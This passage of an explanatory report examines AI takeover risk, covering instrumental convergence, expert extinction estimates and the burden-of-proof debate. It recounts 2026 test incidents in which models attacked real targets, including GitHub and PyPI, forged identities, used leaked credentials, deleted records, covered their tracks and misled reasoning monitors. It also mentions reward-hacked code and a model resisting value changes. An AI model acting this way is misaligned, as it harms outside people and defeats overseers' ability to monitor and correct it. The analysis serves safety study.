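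### How close to a loss of control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts chaired by Bengio, considers what these abilities could lead to when combined. It uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This is broader than defeat in Karnofsky's sense, because it includes cases where the systems don't try to kill or confine anyone.

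The report says that loss of control would require AI systems that can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. The systems would also have to be disposed to use those abilities, and people would have to deploy them with enough access to do harm. The report concludes that current systems show early signs of these abilities but do not have them at a level that would make loss of control possible.

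The report came out in February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face incident and METR's study of Anthropic. Long-term planning and hacking have improved since then, so its conclusion is less certain now. But none of the newer results shows an AI holding out against determined people for long. Preventing countermeasures is probably the hardest of the three abilities to test safely, since a realistic test would involve letting an AI resist shutdown.

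### Are the abilities arriving together?

So far, AI has improved fastest at computer work that can be checked automatically, and much more slowly at choosing research questions. The evidence on laboratory work is older and more limited. This unevenness offers some protection, because an AI that writes excellent code but cannot judge a plan might attack too early or be caught.

How long AI's weaknesses protect people depends largely on whether AI can use its strengths to remove them. Bostrom expected that it could. The most important ability to watch is AI research because, unlike hacking, it could help give later models better judgment or more skill in biology.

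People should become more worried if the weak areas start to improve as fast as the strong ones. For instance, the length of the real tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time might begin to double every few months, as METR's time horizons have. METR's staff might start to find AI-designed tests useful. In security, an AI might complete a long attack against defenders who were actively looking for it, then keep a copy of itself running for weeks while they tried to remove it. A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models could show that many more novices succeed with AI than without it. The most alarming evidence would be a single new model that did much better in all these areas without special training for each, because that would suggest that one general ability lay behind them.

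It would be somewhat reassuring if METR's time horizons grew to months while success on real projects stayed near its present level, or if Anthropic's progress fell back towards its old pace even though Claude led more of the research. Either result would suggest that work a computer cannot check was holding AI back. Repeated failures by AI to survive in realistic tests would also be encouraging, as long as the testers had good reason to think it was trying.

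## Would AIs try? Motives, incidents and expert estimates

An AI capable of a takeover would still be harmless if it had no reason to attack anyone. Karnofsky set aside the question of motive in 2022 by assuming hostile AIs, and many sceptics think the case fails there. The crew of a nuclear-armed submarine could kill millions of people, and an anaesthetist could kill almost any patient, but hardly anyone regards them as threats. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people want to dominate one another because of how they evolved. AI has no such history, so on their view greater intelligence would not give it that desire.

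But people have good reasons to trust anaesthetists, who grew up among other people, trained for years under supervision and would lose their careers and freedom if they murdered someone. An AI has no childhood or career, so its good behaviour has to come mainly from its training.

### How a motive could arise

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power helps with almost any goal. An AI trying to cure a disease can't finish the job if someone switches it off or its developers give it a different goal. Money and computers would usually help it succeed. AIs with very different final goals might therefore all resist shutdown and gather resources, a tendency known as instrumental convergence.

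An invented example shows the logic. Suppose an AI can choose among n outcomes, one of which is being switched off, and its goal ranks them at random. Then

chance that it prefers to stay on = (n − 1) / n

which is 90% with ten outcomes and 99% with a hundred. The weak point is the phrase "at random". Developers choose what to train for, and they try to produce AIs that stop when people ask.

Developers may fail to give an AI the goals they intend, because training rewards results and nobody can simply read an AI's goals from the numbers inside it. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours about models that, when asked for code, write something that only looks as if it works. He thinks they do this because training rewarded whatever the scoring system counted as success, so they learned to try to score well rather than to write the working code their makers wanted.

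In the argument for power-seeking that Karnofsky finds most persuasive, companies will probably next want AIs that can follow very open-ended instructions, such as to make money by any means the AI chooses. If a company trained an AI this way in a hurry and rewarded it for profit without looking closely at how it made the money, the training could reward deceiving people and building up resources first.

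AIs might also develop dangerous motives in other ways. Soares argues, by Karnofsky's account, that nothing can reach human-level intelligence without reasoning in a power-seeking way. Karnofsky debated this with him and said he never understood the reasoning. Another theory is that AIs play roles. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and a stray hint might lead one to act the part of an evil machine. Karnofsky thinks this should be fairly easy to fix. But it weakens the argument from evolution, because an AI that never evolved a wish for status or revenge can still imitate people who did.

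### Why it might not

An AI could have only short-term goals. One that only wants to finish this afternoon's accounts has little to gain from spending months getting rich, and no reason to mind being switched off that evening. An AI could also have many goals that restrain one another. Karnofsky thinks people are like this, and he doesn't find more intelligent people more single-minded. An AI might be able to get more of something it likes by taking over the world, but a strong drive to be honest or a fondness for humans could hold it back.

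Evolution is the usual example of a training process that produced goals it did not select for. Karnofsky points out that it was also close to the strongest training for power-seeking imaginable. Each person had decades to leave as many descendants as possible, by any method, and nobody was watching for bad behaviour and training it out. People did turn out fairly power-seeking, but most do not try to take over the world, and many would give up any amount of power for their children.

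He compared the training of AIs in July 2025 to a career in software engineering, which might teach someone to cheat a little and play office politics. Years earlier, he had expected companies to move quickly to training AIs on open-ended tasks like making money. They had got further than he expected with short tasks whose results were easy to check, and he thought they might reach AI that could automate AI research without ever using open-ended training, which is more dangerous. An AI that never has a realistic chance to seize power during training is never rewarded for trying.

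This is the best reason for optimism about motives, but it depends on decisions that companies can reverse. Karnofsky himself expected the tasks to get longer, perhaps lasting days. Training can also have unintended effects. OpenAI believes, for example, that the agents that attacked Hugging Face applied habits from team training.

### Karnofsky's distinction

Karnofsky separates AI that is "misaligned" from AI that is "misaligned and power-seeking", a phrase he takes from a report by Carlsmith. An AI that cares more about fun and less about health than its makers intended is misaligned. One that schemes to take over the world and remove whatever it dislikes is also power-seeking. Karnofsky sees a huge gap between the two and thinks Yudkowsky barely distinguishes them. Karnofsky would not call humans aligned with the greater good either, but they do a lot of useful work.

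In July 2025 he thought AIs were clearly misaligned in the first sense. They cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" when its developers were apparently only trying to make it less "woke". He saw very little sign of the second. Researchers had looked hard for ambitious AIs, and the closest they had found was a version of Claude that resisted changes to its values, such as its concern for animals. Nobody had seen a model, let loose in some environment, try to put money in its own account or set up a copy of itself that people couldn't shut down. He thought the models were too unreliable to be hiding such behaviour.

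This partly explains why he gives humanity a roughly 50% chance of a good outcome even if it stays reckless. In the conversation itself he sounded slightly more hopeful and said "we'll probably get a happy ending". He imagines a period when AIs are about as capable as people and only partly aligned, but still willing to work. Within a few months they might do millions of person-years of research, including work on aligning more powerful AIs and on ways to enforce agreements between rival developers. If well-behaved AIs controlled most of the computing power, he would expect them to contain the others, much as the police usually contain criminals.

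People would be relying on those AIs to make their successors safe, so the plan would fail if the AIs were secretly power-seeking. The kind of misalignment developers are producing therefore matters a great deal, and researchers gained far more evidence on this in 2026 than Karnofsky had.

### The AISI incident

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AISI noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where Internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in the test had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had deliberately given them Internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

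| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, overstepped in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

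AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve legitimately, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The agent may also have believed that the people it was deceiving were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the test in a simulation and asking the model about its targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

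According to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers edited the summary of past actions that the model was working from to state repeatedly that the target was a real human with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model also wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. Honest confusion should have produced some errors of both kinds. AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning".

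Some models are much less prone to this behavior. When Anthropic replayed the GitHub run from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies.

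### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during its own tests. It disclosed three in July and found the fourth in August. It then searched about 481 million records, found no others as serious, and published the results in September. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same supplier. The models were told that they had no Internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

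Mythos 5 was again responsible for the worst case. It set out to upload malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python packages, which required an email account. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

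The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. It knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the Internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but that may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the scene. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

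Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, since the models kept referring to a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. It had edited the record of the PyPI attack to make it clearer that the environment was real. Mythos 5 then became more willing to admit that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is a little more reassuring than AISI's result, in which plain statements that the target was a real person made no difference.

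In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The improvement suggests training can reduce the problem. But the newer models did harm only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so nobody can be sure how they would behave outside one.

Meta disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models Internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability at another company, Scientific American reported. The Indian Express lists Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among those that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test,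 while Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the Internet by accident and AISI did so deliberately. He said nobody was monitoring any of the tests.

OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar fault, since the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do. That fault is serious in a product that acts for customers, but it does not mean the model had plans of its own.

### Overreach and ambition

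None of these models showed any sign of trying to take power. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and some of the models tried to stop. Stealing passwords to complete an exercise is wrong, but it doesn't show that an AI is seeking power. If completing the exercise is its only goal, it has no use for the passwords afterwards.

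The AISI case is somewhat worse than Anthropic's own four, because the agent tried to cover up what it had done. It also left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Even so, AISI thinks the agent did all this to complete the task.

The incidents still support one part of the argument about motive, Bostrom's prediction that an AI with almost any goal would seek things that would help it reach that goal. Nobody trained Mythos 5 to want phone numbers, false identities or other people's passwords. It went after them because they seemed useful. An AI with a bigger assignment, such as dominating a market for a company, could find nearly unlimited money and influence useful without valuing either for its own sake.

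They also count against the reply that training has made current models considerate. That training seems to have worked fairly well on most of them, since five of the seven models in AISI's test did nothing unsanctioned. But Mythos 5 could say that an attack would hurt someone and then carry it out, so an AI's correct answers about ethics are poor evidence of what it will do. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines an aligned model as one that reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting the limits people set. By that definition, overreach is an alignment failure whatever the model wanted.

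Biased reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic found in tests that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because they accepted Mythos 5's arguments that nothing was real.

A rough calculation suggests how far such incidents should move someone's opinion. Suppose a person thought there was a 10% chance that advanced AIs would seek power. They might expect to see overreach like this with 90% probability if that were so, and with 60% probability if AIs were merely careless. Then

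new odds = (10 / 90) × (0.9 / 0.6) = 1 / 6

which is a chance of about 14%. The inputs are invented, but a modest increase seems right, because careless AIs would produce many of the same incidents. The case that AIs are misaligned in Karnofsky's weaker sense is now very strong.

An AI that kept collecting money or access after finishing its task, or abandoned its task to protect itself, would be much better evidence of power-seeking. Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for something in between in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether four frontier models, working as coding assistants inside an AI company, would sabotage safety research, as a model protecting its own future might. They found no confirmed cases. But those models were older than Mythos 5, and a patient AI would avoid sabotage it thought people might detect.

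### What experts estimate

Many researchers have estimated the overall danger, and AI Impacts ran the largest surveys. Its 2022 survey covered 738 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. The 2023 survey covered 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited, and different respondents saw different versions of the question.

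In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events such as elections, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. For the question about extinction, they estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

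Most of the recent figures come from individuals. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in a video that the chance was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

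| Who | Outcome | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | None | 10% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
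| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Nanda, 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | At least 10% |

### How much the numbers show

The estimates are less similar than they look, because the time spans differ so much. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction between 2026 and 2100 would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%

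The risk may well change over time, but someone who puts it at 10% for the next ten years is far more worried than someone who puts it at 10% for the century. Even Hubinger's time span is slightly unclear. The L.A. Times article says the next decade, but the summary above it says "this decade", which had only three or four years left.

The questions also covered different outcomes. AI Impacts asked about extinction or severe disempowerment, while the others asked only about extinction. Defeat, as Karnofsky defines it, is broader than extinction because it includes captivity, but narrower than the AI Impacts outcome because it excludes a peaceful loss of control. Anyone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone on purpose at 10% should therefore put the chance of defeat at 10% or more.

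Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. In the 2023 survey, the median was higher when the question named loss of human control as the cause than when it allowed any cause, although the first outcome is part of the second and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but the result suggests that many respondents were giving a rough impression. The average can also mislead. In the version with a 100-year limit, it was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers.

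Researchers who have thought hard about the dangers may be more likely to answer such a survey. This selection effect is more obvious with Nanda's estimate, because Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected the videos for a project that lets worried researchers address the public. Hubinger and Nanda both work on safety, a field that attracts people who think the danger is real. Their estimates also aren't independent. Researchers in the field read the same arguments and talk to each other, so similar estimates from them provide much less evidence than if they had reached those estimates separately.

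Some critics suspect a commercial motive for these warnings, because regulation could make it harder for new companies to compete. The employees in the Palisade videos insist that their fears are sincere. Marketing is an unlikely explanation in Coxon's case because he resigned, but sincere forecasts can still be wrong.

A poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 adds little. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. But "major risk" is vague, and the poll gave no probability of extinction. Only 20.4%, or 21 people, named misaligned AI as the greatest danger of the next ten years, compared with 37.9% who named misuse. Even if the respondents had been a random sample,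 the margin of error on most of these results would be eight or nine percentage points.

Estimates like these show that serious concern extends well beyond a few activists to people who build the systems. They cannot measure the risk the way accident records measure the risk of flying, because there are no past cases to count. A single percentage also doesn't show whether someone mainly doubts that AIs would try to take over or that they would succeed.

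After months of argument, the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates still differed about eightfold, so better discussion may not settle the matter. Their record on shorter-term questions helps to some extent. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. But they may not have underestimated the danger to the same degree. A forecaster could give a low figure for extinction mainly because they doubted that AIs would ever want to kill everyone, and success in mathematics isn't evidence about what AIs would want.

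## Should AI be presumed dangerous until shown to be safe?

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and no experiment is likely to settle the matter before companies build much more capable systems, so people need a rule for what to assume until then. Karnofsky's rule is that anyone who creates something able to end civilisation should have to explain why it wouldn't. This puts the burden of proof on AI's creators. If they supply no evidence that it is safe, the presumption that it is dangerous stands.

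### The argument step by step

Karnofsky makes the argument in a few sentences on Cold Takes. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. Very few things could end human civilisation if they tried.
2. AI that could do most human intellectual work would be one of them.
3. Nobody can yet say reliably what such an AI would try to do.
4. If it defeated humanity, people could not reverse the result.
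5. The people who want to build it should therefore have to show that it is safe before they go ahead.

The case for shifting the burden of proof depends on how little we know about AI and whether a disaster would be permanent, at least as much as on whether AI could end civilisation, which is the focus of most of the debate. Navies know a great deal about sailors, so they don't ask a nuclear submarine's crew to prove its good intentions again before each patrol. By contrast, nobody knew how to make early aeroplanes safe, and engineers learned by studying the wreckage. That was a reasonable way to develop aircraft because each crash killed only a few people, but it would have been a terrible way if one crash could have killed everyone.

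The conclusion also needs the moral premise that nobody should expose everyone else to such a risk without good reason to think it is small. Most people accept something like this for nuclear reactors and new medicines. They may still disagree about how small the risk must be, or how much weight to give the people a new technology could save.

The rule would stop most progress if it applied to every invention that might go badly. It would be much less restrictive if it applied only to things that could end civilisation and, as claimed, there are few of them. Karnofsky would like people to develop most other technologies quickly, including many that are now heavily regulated. He told 80,000 Hours that AI is an exception because it would be "the second advanced species ever", the only thing besides humans that could invent its own technology and transform the world. Wiblin agreed and named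 one other exception, creating new diseases to study them.

The comparison with a species assumes that AI will have goals and act on them. If AI remains a tool that does research when asked, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there is less reason to treat it differently from other powerful technologies.

Some people doubt that defeat by AIs would be a bad thing, since AIs might have rights too. Karnofsky would welcome a compromise that respected those rights, but he doesn't expect one from AIs that could defeat humanity. He expects that by default they would run the world according to whatever goals they happened to have, and they might have no interest in beauty or in preventing suffering.

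### Bengio's version

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that nobody knows how to make a human-level AI or a superintelligence behave morally, or even as its developers intend. People who say there is nothing to worry about cannot offer a method that demonstrably controls even current general-purpose systems. With so much at stake, he thinks people should have "very strong evidence" before they accept such reassurances. He finds that many of those he hears are intuitions with no convincing chain of reasoning behind them.

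Bengio wrote this when GPT-4 was still a leading model. His remark about current systems has held up well, as Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's tests showed.

He also explains why developers should not judge the risk alone. If an AI succeeds, its developer collects much of the profit, but if it causes a catastrophe, everyone suffers. He compares this to fossil fuel companies and the climate, and to the drug thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects. Karnofsky suspects that some people in the industry would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history. Even well-meaning developers might misjudge the danger. Bengio notes that when the risks are very uncertain, a group can easily convince itself it will find a solution in time.

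He is also concerned about timing. Before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers thought such abilities were decades away. Laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place, so a government that waits for proof of danger may have no time left to act.

### What a 1% risk amounts to

Suppose there is a 1% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so

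0.01 × 8.3 billion = 83 million expected deaths

By comparison, about 170,000 people die each day from all causes (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or about 62 million a year. The figure of 83 million is an average over a 99% chance that nobody dies in this way and a 1% chance that everybody does.

A large expected loss is a reason for delay only if delay would reduce it:

expected deaths avoided = chance of catastrophe × share of that risk removed × 8.3 billion

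Delay also leads to more deaths if AI would have brought cures sooner. If a safe AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, 62 million people would die for each year of waiting. If it would prevent one death in ten, the figure would be 6.2 million. The table compares these losses with the benefit of a one-year delay, using invented figures for the risk.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share of that risk removed | Expected deaths avoided | Worth 6.2 million deaths? | Worth 62 million deaths? |
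|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.83 million | No | No |
| 1% | 10% | 8.3 million | Yes | No |
| 1% | 80% | 66 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 1% | 8.3 million | Yes | No |
| 10% | 10% | 83 million | Yes | Yes |

How people use the extra year therefore matters as much as the size of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should oppose a pause if they think researchers would learn nothing during it, while someone who puts the risk at 1% should support a pause if they expect researchers to learn a great deal.

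The calculation leaves out people not yet born. Including them makes extinction vastly worse but hardly changes the harm from a short delay. The calculation also assumes that defeat means death, so anyone including captivity would have to decide how bad it is.

It also cannot settle who has the burden of proof, because it requires a probability as an input. The presumption of danger is a rule for people who cannot agree on that probability. Regulators would treat the risk as high until the developer gave them good reason to use a lower figure.

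### Does ignorance favour either side?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) that the burden of proof is on the people who are worried about AI. He says they need to make a more convincing case and are too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

He gave his reasons in an essay, *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels when their use began, and he thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely. He also suspects that reasoning about the future from scratch makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to imagine destruction than to see how a complicated society would hold together.

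Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that uncertainty is no reason to expect safety. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because they didn't know what it would do. Listing dozens of peaceful explanations, such as that the aliens were missionaries or wanted to buy uranium, would not show that they were unlikely to kill everyone, because the possibilities need not be equally likely and anyone can invent more of them.

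Past cases do not settle whether AI should be presumed dangerous. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species of human or pre-human replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second comparison is weaker, because some of those species probably evolved into their successors rather than being killed off by them. Alexander uses it only to show that the answer depends on which comparison a person picks.

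His own rule that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50% also has a problem. A person could know nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, imprison everyone or leave everyone alone, and the three probabilities cannot all be 50%. So ignorance is no more evidence that AI is dangerous than that it is safe. The reason for caution has to be that people can change their minds later if they are too cautious, but may not get the chance if they are too confident.

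Cowen has a better argument, that people cannot choose to stay where they are. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that American dominance and slow technological change are ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do about AI, and might as well get its benefits. He is right that doing nothing is not safe. But other dangers are a reason to add AI only if it would reduce the total danger, and Cowen offers little evidence that it would, beyond saying that it could help with other existential risks. He does support alignment research and has funded some.

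People may also conclude that AI is safe because earlier warnings did not come true. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) uses the example of a doctor who advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows if it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose and the doctor keeps objecting, the doctor will be wrong every time until the patient reaches a dangerous dose. Each safe dose is good evidence about that dose but weaker evidence about the next one. Similarly, years of harmless chatbots are little evidence that an AI that could run a country's power grid would be safe. But a doctor who objected to every dose would not be much help. The doctor should be able to say which test results would make the next dose acceptable.

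### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Another objection is that the case for caution resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite. If a harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else.

This is a problem for some arguments about existential risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström mentions one in *Full speed ahead!*. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The calculation assumes at least 10^16 future people. With so many lives at stake, a politician could use a very small risk to justify almost any policy. Häggström is very worried about AI, but he wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about decision-makers taking the calculation literally.

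Bengio answers that the risk from AI is not tiny, since the median researcher in a 2023 survey put it at 5%. He adds that nobody has to treat the loss as infinite. If only living people count, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to about eight expected deaths, and no government would reorganise its economy to prevent those.

His answer deals with the size of the danger but not the effect of any particular measure. Suppose a law would reduce a 5% risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. That would save 83,000 lives in expectation, but nobody could estimate such a small effect well enough to know that the law wasn't increasing the risk. Advocates of a law therefore need some evidence that it would work, no matter how strong their evidence is that AI is dangerous.

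### Precaution against precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under a strong precautionary principle, governments should restrict anything that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is incomplete. Sunstein argued that this principle gives no guidance, because restrictions can cause serious harm too. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both building advanced AI and stopping others from building it.

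Bostrom lists many ways a pause on AI could go wrong. If the pause exempted national security, research might move to the military, where fewer people could oversee it. Enforcing it might require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. And if people paused too early and saw no benefit, they might refuse to pause again when it mattered.

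Sunstein accepted a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the downsides of the precautions. Karnofsky's argument fits that version because it covers only outcomes from which humanity could not recover. Most of the downsides of caution would still leave society able to change course. For example, delaying a cure is a disaster for those who die waiting, but the survivors can still change the policy.

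People might also never recover from a permanent dictatorship set up to enforce a ban. Anyone who presumes AI is dangerous should therefore be just as demanding about the powers needed to restrain it. Bengio discusses chips that would run only code approved by an authority the participating countries had chosen together. These chips could make a treaty much easier to verify, but they would also give the authority a great deal of power, so the countries would need a way to remove that authority.

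### Bostrom's case against a long delay

Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, has also written the most careful argument that delaying AI does harm. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in a risky operation but will die of the disease without it.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

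(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits come from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, but hardly anyone wants to wait forever. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait if the risk falls each year as safety research advances. The figures below come from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A 10% yearly fall means a 20% risk becomes 18% after one year.

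| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The reasoning behind the table is fairly simple. Leaving out a small correction, waiting a little longer is worthwhile in this model as long as

yearly fall in AI risk > yearly chance of dying × chance that the launch would succeed

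If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year reduces it by 2 percentage points. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. Those people would miss the 80% chance that AI turns out well, so the loss from waiting is 2.5% × 80%, also 2 points. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best wait is short.

But his death rate is too high for this purpose. The 170,000 deaths a day he cites come to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. He gets 2.5% by assuming that people have an average of 40 years left and die at a constant rate, whereas most people's risk of dying is low now and rises as they age. At 0.75%, a year of waiting loses only 0.6 points, and the best wait in the same example grows from eight months to about 11 years. The right wait is somewhat shorter than that, because people alive today will die at a higher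 rate as they get older, but still much longer than eight months. With a starting risk of 5% and the same rate of safety progress, the best wait in the model is still zero.

Bostrom's more detailed models allow for people who care less about the distant future or who dislike gambling with their lives, and these adjustments mostly lengthen the wait. He accepts that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He also notes that the old and the sick have more to gain from speed than the young and healthy do.

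Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. Researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they could study the real system. This is closer to Karnofsky's position than it sounds, since both he and Bostrom want evidence before deployment. But Bostrom's plan requires the finished AI to stay under control while researchers study it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

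Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people who are alive today. Bostrom says so openly, and he appears to have written in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not defend this as the correct view. He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, at a time when policymakers might act on it.

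Häggström's other objection is about consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks developers should get a solid majority of the world's population to agree before they build superintelligence. Bostrom's surgery analogy supports him here, because a surgeon who was sure that an operation would help would still have to ask the patient.

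### Would caution hand the lead to someone else?

Cowen warned that if Americans waited, they would face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. Bengio shares the concern about authoritarian governments but answers that a superintelligence nobody controlled would threaten every country. The Chinese and American governments would both lose, so they have a common interest in preventing it.

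A common interest is not enough if each side suspects the other of cheating, and software is easy to hide. Bengio thinks verification has a better chance if it relies on chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. He admits this would fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train AI.

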